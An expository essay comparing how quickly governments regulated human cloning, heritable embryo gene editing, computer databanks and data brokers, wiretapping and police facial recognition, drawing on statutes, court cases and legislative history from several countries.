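Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, which was how its drafters expected someone to try cloning. But Dolly the sheep was cloned by replacing the nucleus of an egg, which the Act did not prohibit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority believed it could still refuse a licence for human cloning, because the result would be an embryo. The Pro-Life Alliance argued in court that the Act defined embryos as products of fertilisation, which excluded cloned ones. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001, leaving human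 cloning unregulated. The government rushed a bill through Parliament, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December. It made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Two higher courts later decided that the 1990 Act had always covered cloned embryos. If they were right, Britain regulated human cloning before Dolly. If not, the lag was nearly five years measured from Dolly, or nineteen days measured from the High Court's ruling.

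| Place | Binding rule against cloning people | Lag from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Infertility act, November 1984 | −12 years |
| Germany | Embryo Protection Act, December 1990 | −6 years |
| California | Moratorium, October 1997 | 7 months |
| Council of Europe | Cloning protocol, in force March 2001 | 4 years |
| Britain | Human Reproductive Cloning Act, December 2001 | 5 years |
| China | Criminal provision, December 2020 | 24 years |
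| United States | No federal statute | almost 30 years so far |

Victoria and Germany wrote their bans into laws about IVF and embryos long before anyone cloned a mammal from an adult cell. Of the other jurisdictions, only California passed a binding rule within the year. The famously quick reaction to cloning consisted largely of speeches, bills, a funding order and a declaration.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

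Members of Congress introduced some 44 bills on human cloning within about seven years of Dolly, by the Center for Public Integrity's count, but none became law. The first serious attempt came in February 1998, weeks after Chicago physicist Richard Seed said he would clone people. The bill would also have outlawed research cloning, and its sponsors won only 42 of the 60 votes they needed to advance it in the Senate.

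The House of Representatives passed a total ban on human cloning on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The bill would have prohibited cloning human embryos for any purpose and importing products derived from them. In April 2002 President George W. Bush endorsed the Senate version, sponsored by Sam Brownback, and forty Nobel laureates opposed it. Four senators from both parties offered a rival bill to ban only reproductive cloning. In February 2003 the House again passed a total ban, with prison terms of up to ten years, but neither House bill passed the Senate.

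Each of these bills would have made it a crime to clone a baby, so a large majority evidently wanted at least that. Yet in 2003 the House defeated a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning, for ten years. Supporters of the total ban argued that nobody could enforce a partial one (Congressional Research Service, 2003), because once laboratories held cloned embryos, an inspector could hardly stop somebody from implanting one. Critics replied that the total ban would curtail medical research and keep Americans from getting treatments developed abroad.

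Unlike the argument about enforcement, another objection to the partial ban depended on a sacred value. Many supporters of the total ban believed that a cloned embryo was a human life. A partial ban would have let scientists make such embryos as long as they destroyed them, which these legislators considered worse than no law. Someone who opposes two practices because of their consequences will normally accept a bill that stops one of them, but someone who holds embryos sacred may refuse because voting for the bill would mean endorsing the other practice. The creation taboo therefore helped to block a ban on cloning, even though it had also made such a ban popular.

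The stalemate also had more ordinary causes. The Senate's rules let a minority block a bill, and neither side could find the sixty votes needed to overcome that. A statute may also have seemed less urgent because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, claimed that existing law already let it regulate human cloning, as Knowles notes.

Legislatures with clearer majorities settled the question in different ways. Michigan outlawed both reproductive and research cloning in 1998. California replaced its moratorium in 2002 with a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and left research cloning legal. The British Parliament had permitted research cloning months before it banned reproductive cloning. When the High Court exposed a gap in the law, ministers could therefore introduce a bill that dealt only with reproductive cloning.

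The United Nations divided along the same line as Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost every government supported that aim. Costa Rica, the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban research cloning. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research cloning.

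### Bans older than the tool

CRISPR, the tool that made embryo editing practical, dates from 2012. Its guide molecule finds a chosen stretch of DNA, and its enzyme cuts the DNA there. As the cell repairs the cut, scientists can try to make it copy in a new sequence.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act had banned heritable genetic changes 22 years earlier. Anyone who altered the genes of human egg or sperm cells, or of the embryonic cells that give rise to them, faced up to five years in prison if the altered cells might be used for reproduction. The Oviedo Convention, the biomedicine treaty to which the Council of Europe later attached its cloning protocol, opened for signature in April 1997. Its Article 13 allows doctors to modify a person's genome to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, but only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The convention came into force in December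 1999, but it binds only the countries that ratified it, and Germany and Britain never signed it.

Other countries also acted well before CRISPR. Costa Rica's 1995 decree made manipulation of an embryo's genetic code "absolutely prohibited", and Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 banned any genetic alteration that descendants could inherit, according to tables compiled by Baylis and colleagues.

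The wording of some statutes suggests that the creation taboo explains at least part of this foresight. Uruguay forbids procedures aimed at the "alteration of the human species", and a 2018 law in Burundi forbids genetic manipulation that would "denature" the species.

The German case fits the taboo explanation less well. Germans had debated genetic engineering as a threat to human nature, but their government justified the clause on inherited genetic changes by the dangers of making them. It argued that nobody could perfect the technique without experimenting on people, and that the failures would be irreversible. A taboo may well have made that argument persuasive.

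Most of these early bans were also clauses in laws about something else. Germany was regulating embryo research, and Costa Rica and Canada were regulating IVF. Drafters already writing a fertility law can add a paragraph on gene editing at almost no political risk, since no clinic offers it and no patient wants it yet. The negative lags therefore partly reflect when each country regulated IVF, which in Canada's case was more than 25 years after the first IVF birth. Probably none of these legislatures would have passed a separate law against a technique that did not exist.

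### From the first edited embryos to China's criminal law

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of gene editing in human embryos. The researchers tried to repair the gene behind an inherited blood disorder in 86 embryos that could not have become babies because two sperm had entered each egg. Only a few embryos took up the intended repair, and the editing tool also cut DNA in the wrong places.

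Congress responded that December with a rider, a paragraph in the annual spending law. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. The rider prohibits the agency from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The application is "deemed to have not been received", so the trial cannot begin. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Congress has renewed the rider every year, which effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

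The rider is a condition on funding, but it binds far more people than the 1997 cloning order, which restricted only researchers who took federal money. Because the rider restricts the regulator whose permission everyone needs, private clinics cannot avoid it by paying for the work themselves.

Congress had failed for years to ban cloning, but it passed this restriction within eight months. One reason is that the restriction was a rider on a spending bill, which Congress must pass to keep the government running, so it didn't need a separate vote. The rider also doesn't cover laboratory work. Privately funded American researchers may edit embryos as long as no pregnancy follows, so supporters of research had little reason to oppose it. Congress had in effect enacted a partial ban on gene editing, which it had been unable to agree on for cloning.

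In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Chinese health ministry rules of 2003 already forbade what he had done but carried no criminal penalty. China did not yet have a crime that fitted the case, so in December 2019 a court convicted him under a general law about doctors of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

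In December 2020, China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. That was two years after the gene-edited twins and nearly 24 years after Dolly. The Chinese authorities had disapproved of human cloning since the 1990s, but they made it a crime only when a scandal over gene editing prompted them to. As with Jacobs's kidney business in Virginia, a named person's shocking act seems to have mattered more than a standing taboo.

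| Rule | Lag from first edited embryos (April 2015) | Lag from first edited babies (November 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | −24 years | −28 years |
| Costa Rica, IVF decree, 1995 | −20 years | −24 years |
| Oviedo Convention, in force 1999 | −15 years | −19 years |
| Canada, Assisted Human Reproduction Act, 2004 | −11 years | −15 years |
| United States, spending rider, 2015 | 8 months | −3 years |
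| China, criminal provision, 2020 | 5½ years | 2 years |

The widest count of such rules is in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), which covers 106 countries, 96 of them with relevant policies. Of those 96, 75 (78 per cent) prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, though five of the 75 allow exceptions. The other 21 have policies that are unclear or do not address the question. No country expressly permits starting such a pregnancy.

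These figures include non-binding guidelines and professional codes as well as statutes and treaties, and some of the prohibitions do not target gene editing. The survey classes Benin's law as a prohibition, for example, although the provisions it quotes never mention genes. They forbid every method of assisted procreation that the law does not list. Two of the four researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that wants heritable editing kept off limits, but the team published the text of each policy so that readers can check the classifications.

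The same survey found much less agreement about editing embryos that will never leave the laboratory. The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that 23 of the 96 countries prohibit such research, 11 expressly permit it, 6 have unclear policies and 56 have no policy on it. Scientists destroy the embryos in this research, which offends people who regard an embryo as a person. Yet far more governments have acted against the creation of edited babies. If a taboo underlies these laws, it is usually against making altered people, and respect for embryos has a weaker effect in fewer countries.

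### The same tool in a patient's own cells

Doctors can use CRISPR to treat patients without changing the DNA their children will inherit. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease. Clinicians take blood stem cells from the patient, edit them to produce fetal haemoglobin, and return them. Doctors in Philadelphia have since treated a baby boy with a CRISPR treatment designed for him alone, which corrected one letter of DNA in his liver cells, as Undark describes.

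These treatments went through the same procedure as any new medicine, with an application, trials, and a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks, so no legislature needed to pass a special statute for them. In 2022, a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his CRISPR treatment, but trials of other such treatments continued. For embryos, by contrast, American law prevents the FDA from even beginning that assessment.

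Comparing gene editing in patients with gene editing in embryos is close to a natural experiment, because the tool is the same but people object far more to its use in embryos. However, the dangers also differ. Descendants could inherit a mistake made in an embryo, while a mistake in a patient's liver affects only that patient. Doctors also cannot check an edited embryo properly, because they can safely remove only a few cells from it at an early stage, and editing often produces a mosaic, in which some cells carry the change and others do not. The sample may show no errors even when the rest of the embryo is damaged.

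The need for embryo editing is also smaller. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their IVF embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disorder. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. A regulator who held no creation taboo could reasonably approve Casgevy and refuse embryo editing.

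Safety concerns explain the form of the bans less easily. A legislature worried only about risk could set a test for the technique to pass or give the ban an expiry date, as the American commission proposed for cloning in 1997. Seventy countries in the Baylis survey prohibit heritable editing with no exceptions. These bans seem to reflect opposition to the technique whatever its consequences, although some drafters may have seen no point in setting conditions for something decades away.

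### Precise edits, and companies that want the ban reopened

For several years, the safety argument was easy to defend. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR to repair a gene in human embryos, the repair failed in about half of them. Some lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome, which Egli said had "absolutely catastrophic consequences", as Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues introduced in 2016, chemically converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands.

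Two teams have now used it with far better results. In June 2026 researchers in Britain, under a licence from the HFEA, disabled a gene called NANOG in embryos and showed that the cells that form the body cannot develop without it. The University of Cambridge, which led the work, notes that British law would not allow anyone to use the technique to have a baby. In September Egli's team reported in Nature that it had changed single letters in three genes in one-cell embryos. In some experiments every cell of the resulting embryo carried the change. But the editor also caused some large deletions and unplanned changes nearby, and some embryos became mosaics. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* quotes Egli on clinical use: "it is currently not possible to do so safely".

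Egli expects the results to discourage misuse, but others expect the opposite. Alexis Komor, a base-editing specialist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening of IVF embryos, supported the study (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

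Several start-ups want to create genetically modified babies. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which called for changes to the rider before it closed in March 2026. She then started Origin Genomics. Bootstrap Bio also promotes the prospect of more intelligent children.

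The companies and many of their critics argue almost entirely from consequences. Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely, one of the critics, told Stein (2025), "The things you are breaking are babies." Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated in 2025 that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade, whereas a biologist at the company Nucleostream told investors and enthusiasts in Berkeley that one to two years might be enough.

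Other objections concern equality and pressure. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents to edit their embryos reluctantly, because others have done so. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and could change a future child's skin colour. This worry about rights has arisen before embryo editing has any customers, which is earlier than the hypothesis would suggest.

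Some of the companies have also considered working abroad. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Undark, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has mentioned trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says that it will work only in the United States and obey US law, so the rider is its main obstacle. Germany or Canada would have to repeal a criminal statute to permit edited babies, whereas the US rider lapses unless Congress renews it every year. If Congress failed to renew it even once, the FDA could treat an application to edit an embryo like any other request to test a new medicine.

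## How soon were computer databanks and data brokers regulated?

Legislators in West Germany, the United States and Sweden passed four laws on files about people between 1970 and 1974, before ordinary people owned computers. These early laws contradict the idea that threats to privacy are always regulated late. American data brokers, however, faced no law aimed at them until 2018. People debated both databanks and data brokers as matters of privacy, so that framing alone cannot explain why the first laws took a few years and the later ones half a century.

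### Four laws in five years

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first law on automatic data processing on 7 October 1970. It covered only the state's own records, limited what officials could do with the data, and let people have errors corrected. It also created a data protection commissioner, whom the state parliament elects. The first commissioner, Willi Birkelbach, was appointed in June 1971, according to the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators.

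The US Fair Credit Reporting Act came nineteen days after the Hessian law, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. Credit bureaus compile files on people's debts and sell reports to lenders, insurers and employers, and in 1970 they also collected gossip. The press report *U.S. moves to curb prying* describes how the largest bureau, Retail Credit, with 45 million files, advised an insurer against covering two women because neighbours had hinted that they were lesbians. The insurer refused to cover them, and the women had no way to find out why.

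Under the Act, a company that turns someone down because of a report must name the bureau that supplied it, and the bureau must recheck or delete any item the person disputes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, says that bureaus may release reports only to lenders, employers and others with a "permissible purpose".

Sweden's Data Act, which parliament adopted on 12 April 1973, was the first national data protection law. It covered companies as well as the state, and it required advance permission for essentially every computer file on people. Later amendments required full permission only for the riskier files. The procedure below, as translated in the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), was in force in 1989.

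Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on identifiable people first had to apply to the Data Inspection Board for a licence. Some files also needed the Board's specific permission, including files on crime, health, race, politics or religion, files that drew on other files, and files on outsiders (people who were not the keeper's own members, employees or customers). For these files, the Board judged whether the file would intrude unduly on privacy, considering the kind and amount of data, their source, and what the people in it were likely to think of it. An applicant who wanted to register outsiders also had to show special reasons.

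If the Board gave permission, it fixed the file's purpose and could set conditions on what the keeper recorded, passed on and deleted. The keeper had to correct errors and, once a year, tell anyone who made a written request what the file held on them. Inspectors could enter the premises, and the Board could close a file that broke the rules if nothing milder would work. Keeping a file without permission carried up to a year in prison. Files that the government or parliament had ordered were exempt, although the Board had to give its opinion first.

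The US Privacy Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 31 December 1974, set up no licensing system. It limits what personal information federal agencies may collect and share, and lets people see and correct their records, and sue. Zang (2024), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, traces these rights to a government advisory committee's 1973 code of "fair information practice", which held that no system of personal records should be secret. The Act gave broad exemptions to police and intelligence agencies. It created a commission to study databanks, rather than a regulator with enforcement powers. Zang argues that federal courts then weakened the Act further by reading it narrowly.

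### A data centre, credit bureaus and a census

The controversy in the United States began in April 1965, when a committee of economists chaired by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended a national data centre to preserve federal statistics and make them available to researchers. According to Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, twenty agencies then held some 600 major data sets on 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not tell what data the agencies held.

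The planners had hardly thought about privacy. Edgar Dunn, the consultant who reviewed the proposal for the government, later called how little he had said about privacy "a gigantic oversight". At House hearings in July 1966, supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Cornelius Gallagher, the subcommittee's chairman, accepted that they did not intend to build such a system, but worried about later pressure to add more and more personal information. In August 1968 his subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

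According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the hearings also revealed that private credit bureaus were already keeping the public under surveillance. Credit Data Corporation had opened the first computerised bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, and its competitors were rushing to catch up. In March 1969 CBS News described how it had invented a company, rented a mailbox for it and written to twenty bureaus for reports on individuals. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970.

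Congress took longer to regulate the federal government's own files. A four-year Senate study under Sam Ervin found 858 federal databanks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. The hearings had begun six years before the Watergate break-in, so the scandal did not start the campaign for the Privacy Act, though it may have helped the bill pass. Ervin also chaired the Senate's Watergate committee, and people often describe the Act as a product of the scandal, but History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* argues that this misses its longer origins.

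In the early 1960s, Swedish politicians saw computers as useful office machines that needed no political control. Critical proposals in parliament became common only between 1969 and 1970. Ilshammar's *When Computers Became Dangerous* (2007) counted parliamentary proposals and questions about computers from 1960 to 1973, and also drew on newspapers, committee minutes and interviews with participants.

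The first complaint in Sweden's parliament was about something very like data broking. In 1967 a company used the country's law on public access to official documents to microfilm a housing authority's records on applicants, then put the data on a computer and offered it for sale. Kurt Hugosson, a new Social Democratic member who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, asked the justice minister to change the law. The minister agreed that combining public records could violate privacy, but proposed nothing immediately. After Hugosson and a colleague introduced bills in January 1969, the government appointed the committee that later drafted the Data Act.

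The census of October 1970 turned this into a national controversy. Its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but people had become more worried about what computers could do with the answers. Critics objected that officials could use personal code numbers to link separate files, that the statistics agency sold personal data to companies, and that landlords collected the forms. In 1972 opposition parties from right and left blocked funds for a central population register until parliament passed a data law.

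The public may have been calmer than the press. In a survey by the statistics agency that autumn, 71 per cent of respondents thought the census had been useful, and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about giving some of the details. The agency was defending its own census, but nobody seems to have run an independent poll. If the agency's figures are roughly right, Sweden got an early privacy law without widespread public outrage.

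### Was the databank a desecration or a threat?

Some opponents of the American data centre sounded as if it offended something sacred. The Christian Science Monitor was "frankly repelled". Rabbi Norman Lamm wrote that Jewish law and universal morality must reject the plan as "abhorrent". Time magazine reported that Gallagher and others saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". The usual Swedish word for privacy, *integritet*, suggests the sanctity of private life as well as independence and autonomy.

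But the reasons these people gave were mostly about power. Lamm predicted that the centre, once built, would take in ever more information, whether or not it was needed or accurate. Canon Michael Hamilton, preaching at Washington Cathedral, asked what would happen if a tyrant gained control of the files, but thought the country should go ahead cautiously. The Wall Street Journal argued that free people should rely on laws rather than on officials' good intentions. Charles Reich, a Yale law professor, told Gallagher's subcommittee that secretly sending out bad information about someone denied that person due process.

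The Swedish arguments were political too. Newspapers warned of an Orwellian state, conservatives and liberals feared officials with too much information, and the Communists worried more about private companies. In Hesse, the data protection commissioner's office, the Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter (1976), summed up its guiding idea as "Datenschutz ist Bürgerrecht" ("data protection is a citizen's right"). West Germans sometimes invoked the Nazi past, but Frohman concludes in *The Politics of Personal Information* that this rhetoric explains little. He sees their privacy politics as a reaction to the growing power of administrators, common to Western countries at the time.

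The laws are consistent with a political explanation. People who thought computer files desecrated private life would have wanted to ban them, and some Swedes did propose banning the files or the code numbers, but Parliament chose to require permits instead. The statistics agency accepted this compromise, and Ilshammar notes that the files could largely continue to grow. In 1973 the government estimated that Sweden had about 4,000 computer files containing personal data and would add roughly 500 a year.

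If defenders of the hypothesis cited Lamm and the Monitor to reclassify databanks as a sacred case, they would have to explain why privacy was sacred enough to produce laws in the early 1970s but did so little to restrain data brokers over the next forty years.

### The trade that the 1970s laws missed

A data broker gathers records from sources such as shops, magazine subscriptions, warranty cards, social media and other brokers. It matches records about the same person and infers details the records do not contain, such as income, religion or illness. It sells profiles or lists of people to advertisers, companies checking for fraud, and anyone who uses a people-search website.

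The FTC (2014) examined nine American data brokers. One held 700 billion pieces of data, and another added more than three billion every month. The brokers sorted people into categories such as "Rural Everlasting", for single people over 66 with little education or money, and "Biker Enthusiasts". A motorcycle shop could use the second category to offer discounts, but an insurer could use it to identify risky customers. Seven of the nine brokers had shared data with another broker in the study, so someone who found an error might struggle to trace its source.

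American laws of the 1970s covered little of this trade. The Privacy Act binds federal agencies, not companies. Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends largely on how buyers will use the information. The Act covers a record of someone's purchases if a company sells it for judging loan applications, but generally not if the company sells it for choosing who receives a catalogue. Brokers that sold marketing lists or ran people-search sites could therefore avoid most of the Act's duties by not selling data for decisions about credit, insurance or hiring.

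In 1971 Arthur Miller, a law professor, told Ervin's subcommittee that people did not know about many of the electronic records that agencies, corporations and universities kept on them. He suggested an independent overseer for federal databanks "and perhaps even in the private sector", but the Privacy Act did not create one.

### The American response, 2009 to 2026

The FTC asked Congress for legislation covering data brokers in 2009 and again in 2012, according to Mondaq's *In Long Awaited Report on Data Brokers FTC Expresses Concerns*. In 2014 the FTC proposed a central website where brokers would identify themselves and people could learn how to see their data and opt out. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Edward Markey had introduced a bill that February, but data-driven industries resisted such measures, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Calls for Consumer Disclosure by Data Brokers*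 (2014), and Congress did not pass the bill.

Vermont passed the first American law aimed at data brokers in May 2018. Brokers had to register with the state every year, disclose whether people could opt out, and meet basic security standards. The law did not give people a right to see their data or have it deleted.

California created a similar register in 2019 and went much further with the Delete Act of October 2023. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to tell every registered broker to delete their data by making a single request on a state website. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the site at least every 45 days and carry out the requests. A broker can be fined $200 a day for each request it ignores. The law exempts some information that other statutes cover, including credit reports, and does not apply to data that a company collected from its own customers.

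Congress has regulated only parts of the trade. In December 2022 it barred brokers from knowingly selling the home addresses and similar details of federal judges who ask for protection. In April 2024 it prohibited them from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The House had approved the 2024 measure 414 to 0, and members debated it as a matter of national security. It left brokers free to sell the same data to most other buyers.

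The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, tried to extend the 1970 credit law instead. In December 2024 it proposed that companies selling information on people's income, credit history or debts be treated as credit bureaus, whatever the buyer's purpose. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025 under new leadership.

### European brokers under general rules

European legislators mostly avoided this problem by regulating personal data in general. Sweden's law applied to brokers without naming them. Under the 1989 text, a company like the one that sold the housing records would have needed specific permission, both because its data came from another file and because the people in it were not its customers. The law also provided for a state register of names and addresses that private users could consult. People who disliked direct mail could have a note added to their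 entry.

West Germany's federal law of 1977 and France's of 1978 also covered private companies, and the European Union adopted a directive for all its members in October 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced it in 2018. Under the regulation, a broker needs a lawful ground for using personal data. It must normally tell people if it obtained their data from someone else, and it must stop using the data for direct marketing if they object.

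Not every European country adopted general rules early. The British government opposed a privacy bill in 1970 and appointed a committee to study the subject, but told it to leave out the public sector. Britain had no data protection statute until 1984. A law that covers brokers also may not restrain them in practice. Ilshammar says the Swedish Act restricted access to personal data "at least on paper".

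### Both lags for databanks and brokers

Neither technology has an obvious first demonstration comparable to Dolly the sheep. In the table, databanks count as demonstrated from 1951, when the US Census Bureau began using the UNIVAC computer, and as widely used from 1965, when the first computerised credit bureau opened. Data brokers count as demonstrated from 1967, based on the Swedish housing records, and as widely used from 1969, when the company that became Acxiom, one of the nine brokers in the FTC's study, was founded. All figures are approximate.

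| Technology and rule | Lag from demonstration | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Databanks: Hesse, 1970 | 19½ years | 5 years |
| Databanks: US Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | 19½ years | 5 years |
| Databanks: Sweden, 1973 | 22 years | 8 years |
| Databanks: US Privacy Act, 1974 | 24 years | 9½ years |
| Brokers: Sweden, 1973 (general law) | 5½ years | 4 years |
| Brokers: European Union, 1995 (general law) | 28 years | 26 years |
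| Brokers: Vermont, 2018 | 50½ years | 49 years |
| Brokers: US law on foreign sales, 2024 | 56½ years | 55 years |
| Brokers: California deletion duty, 2026 | 59 years | 57 years |

Whether IVF or databanks were regulated sooner depends on the starting point. Britain regulated IVF twelve years after it was first demonstrated, a much shorter gap than any of these governments had for databanks. But it regulated IVF ten years after the technology came into wide use, slightly longer than the slowest of the four databank laws took. The hypothesis predicts that IVF, which was framed in sacred terms, would be regulated sooner by both measures.

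The Fair Credit Reporting Act is less clearly an early law than its date suggests. Congress passed it soon after credit reporting was computerised, but it also covered paper files, and Retail Credit had been in business since 1899, 71 years before the Act.

The two general laws in the table gave European brokers legal duties long before Vermont's brokers had any, though neither law was aimed at brokers. Much of the contrast between early databank laws and late broker laws is therefore specific to the United States. It arose because Congress wrote separate rules for federal agencies and credit bureaus but none for the companies that fell outside both groups.

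Public awareness also affected how soon regulation came. Every Swedish household received a census form, and American newspapers reported on a planned federal data centre. By contrast, the FTC's chairwoman said in 2014 that many consumers did not know data brokers existed. People on a marketing list are usually unaware of it, unlike someone whom an insurer has turned down.

American legislators have acted faster on privacy when there was an identifiable victim. The Global Privacy Assembly traces the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 to a newspaper article on the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. In July 2020 a gunman who had compiled a dossier on Judge Esther Salas killed her son at their home. New Jersey restricted the publication of judges' addresses within four months, and Congress passed a law on judges' data in 2022. But after a man murdered Amy Boyer in New Hampshire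 in 1999, having bought her workplace address from an internet broker, Congress still passed no general law on data brokers.

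## How soon were surveillance and algorithmic scoring regulated?

American legislators protected private messages from eavesdroppers a century before they worried about databanks, although limits on eavesdropping by the police took much longer. The historian Brian Hochman explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America* that California made wiretapping a crime in 1862, just after the telegraph reached the West Coast. Two years later, a stockbroker named D.C. Williams became the first person convicted of it, for listening in on corporate telegraph lines and selling what he heard to traders.

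### Wiretapping, from the telegraph to 1968

By 1928, intercepting a telegraph or telephone message was a crime in 26 states, according to a list Justice Louis Brandeis compiled in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Olmstead v. United States*. Washington State had passed its law in 1909. Nevertheless, federal Prohibition officers in Seattle tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, who ran a liquor-smuggling business. They attached wires to his lines in the basement of an office building and in the streets near his associates' houses, listened for nearly five months, and filled 775 typed pages with notes.

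The Supreme Court upheld Olmstead's conviction five to four. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Chief Justice William Howard Taft read this as a list of material things. The officers had entered no house and taken no object, so in his view they had not searched anything. He added that Congress could make wiretap evidence inadmissible.

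The dissenters wrote almost as if a sacred value were at stake. Brandeis quoted an older judgment that called personal security, liberty and property a "sacred right", and Oliver Wendell Holmes called the officers' work "dirty business". They lost by one vote, and Congress took six more years to act.

On paper, the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited almost all wiretapping. But the Justice Department interpreted it as forbidding officers only from intercepting a message and then divulging it outside the government, so they could still listen. The legal scholar Herman Schwartz writes that this interpretation left the statute with little effect. Federal and state officials and private parties tapped extensively, and prosecutors brought few cases over the next 34 years.

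The public put little pressure on lawmakers to regulate wiretapping. Hochman finds that ordinary Americans began to notice it only in the 1920s and did not see it as a national problem until the 1950s. Even then, they worried mainly about private detectives, whom a suspicious husband could hire to tap his own telephone.

The Supreme Court reversed its position in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth from which Charles Katz passed on betting information. The agents had not entered the booth, but the Court held that they had searched it, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States*. Six months later, on 19 June 1968, Congress enacted the federal wiretap law, Title III, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*.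 It bans most wiretapping but lets police tap a line if a judge approves and the suspected crime is one the law lists. Title III was therefore more permissive than the law it replaced, but it mattered more because it gave police a lawful way to gather wiretap evidence, and evidence they gathered any other way was useless to them.

### Facial recognition, banned and unbanned

A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, the software compares their list with those of people already on file. Police can use it on a single photograph from a crime scene or on everyone who walks past a camera.

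In January 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of the crowd entering the Super Bowl. Newspapers called it the "Snooper Bowl", but no ban followed. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get consent before they collect scans of people's faces or fingerprints, but it exempts government agencies.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In the ordinance, the city found that the danger to civil rights substantially outweighed the supposed benefits, that the technology would worsen racial injustice, and that it threatened people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring". The city passed this rights-based ban before any American had publicly reported a wrongful arrest caused by a false match. The ban caused little disruption because the city's police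 were not using the technology, and it did not cover businesses or federal agencies.

Several places followed San Francisco in restricting facial recognition, but soon loosened or dropped their restrictions. In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's permission, then a year later allowed software that met an accuracy standard. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and let police use it again for violent crimes in 2022, as murders rose. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. No legislature that outlawed cloning babies appears to have relaxed its ban, though none has faced requests from police to use the technique.

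Even the limits that remained were hard to enforce. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for two years New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects.

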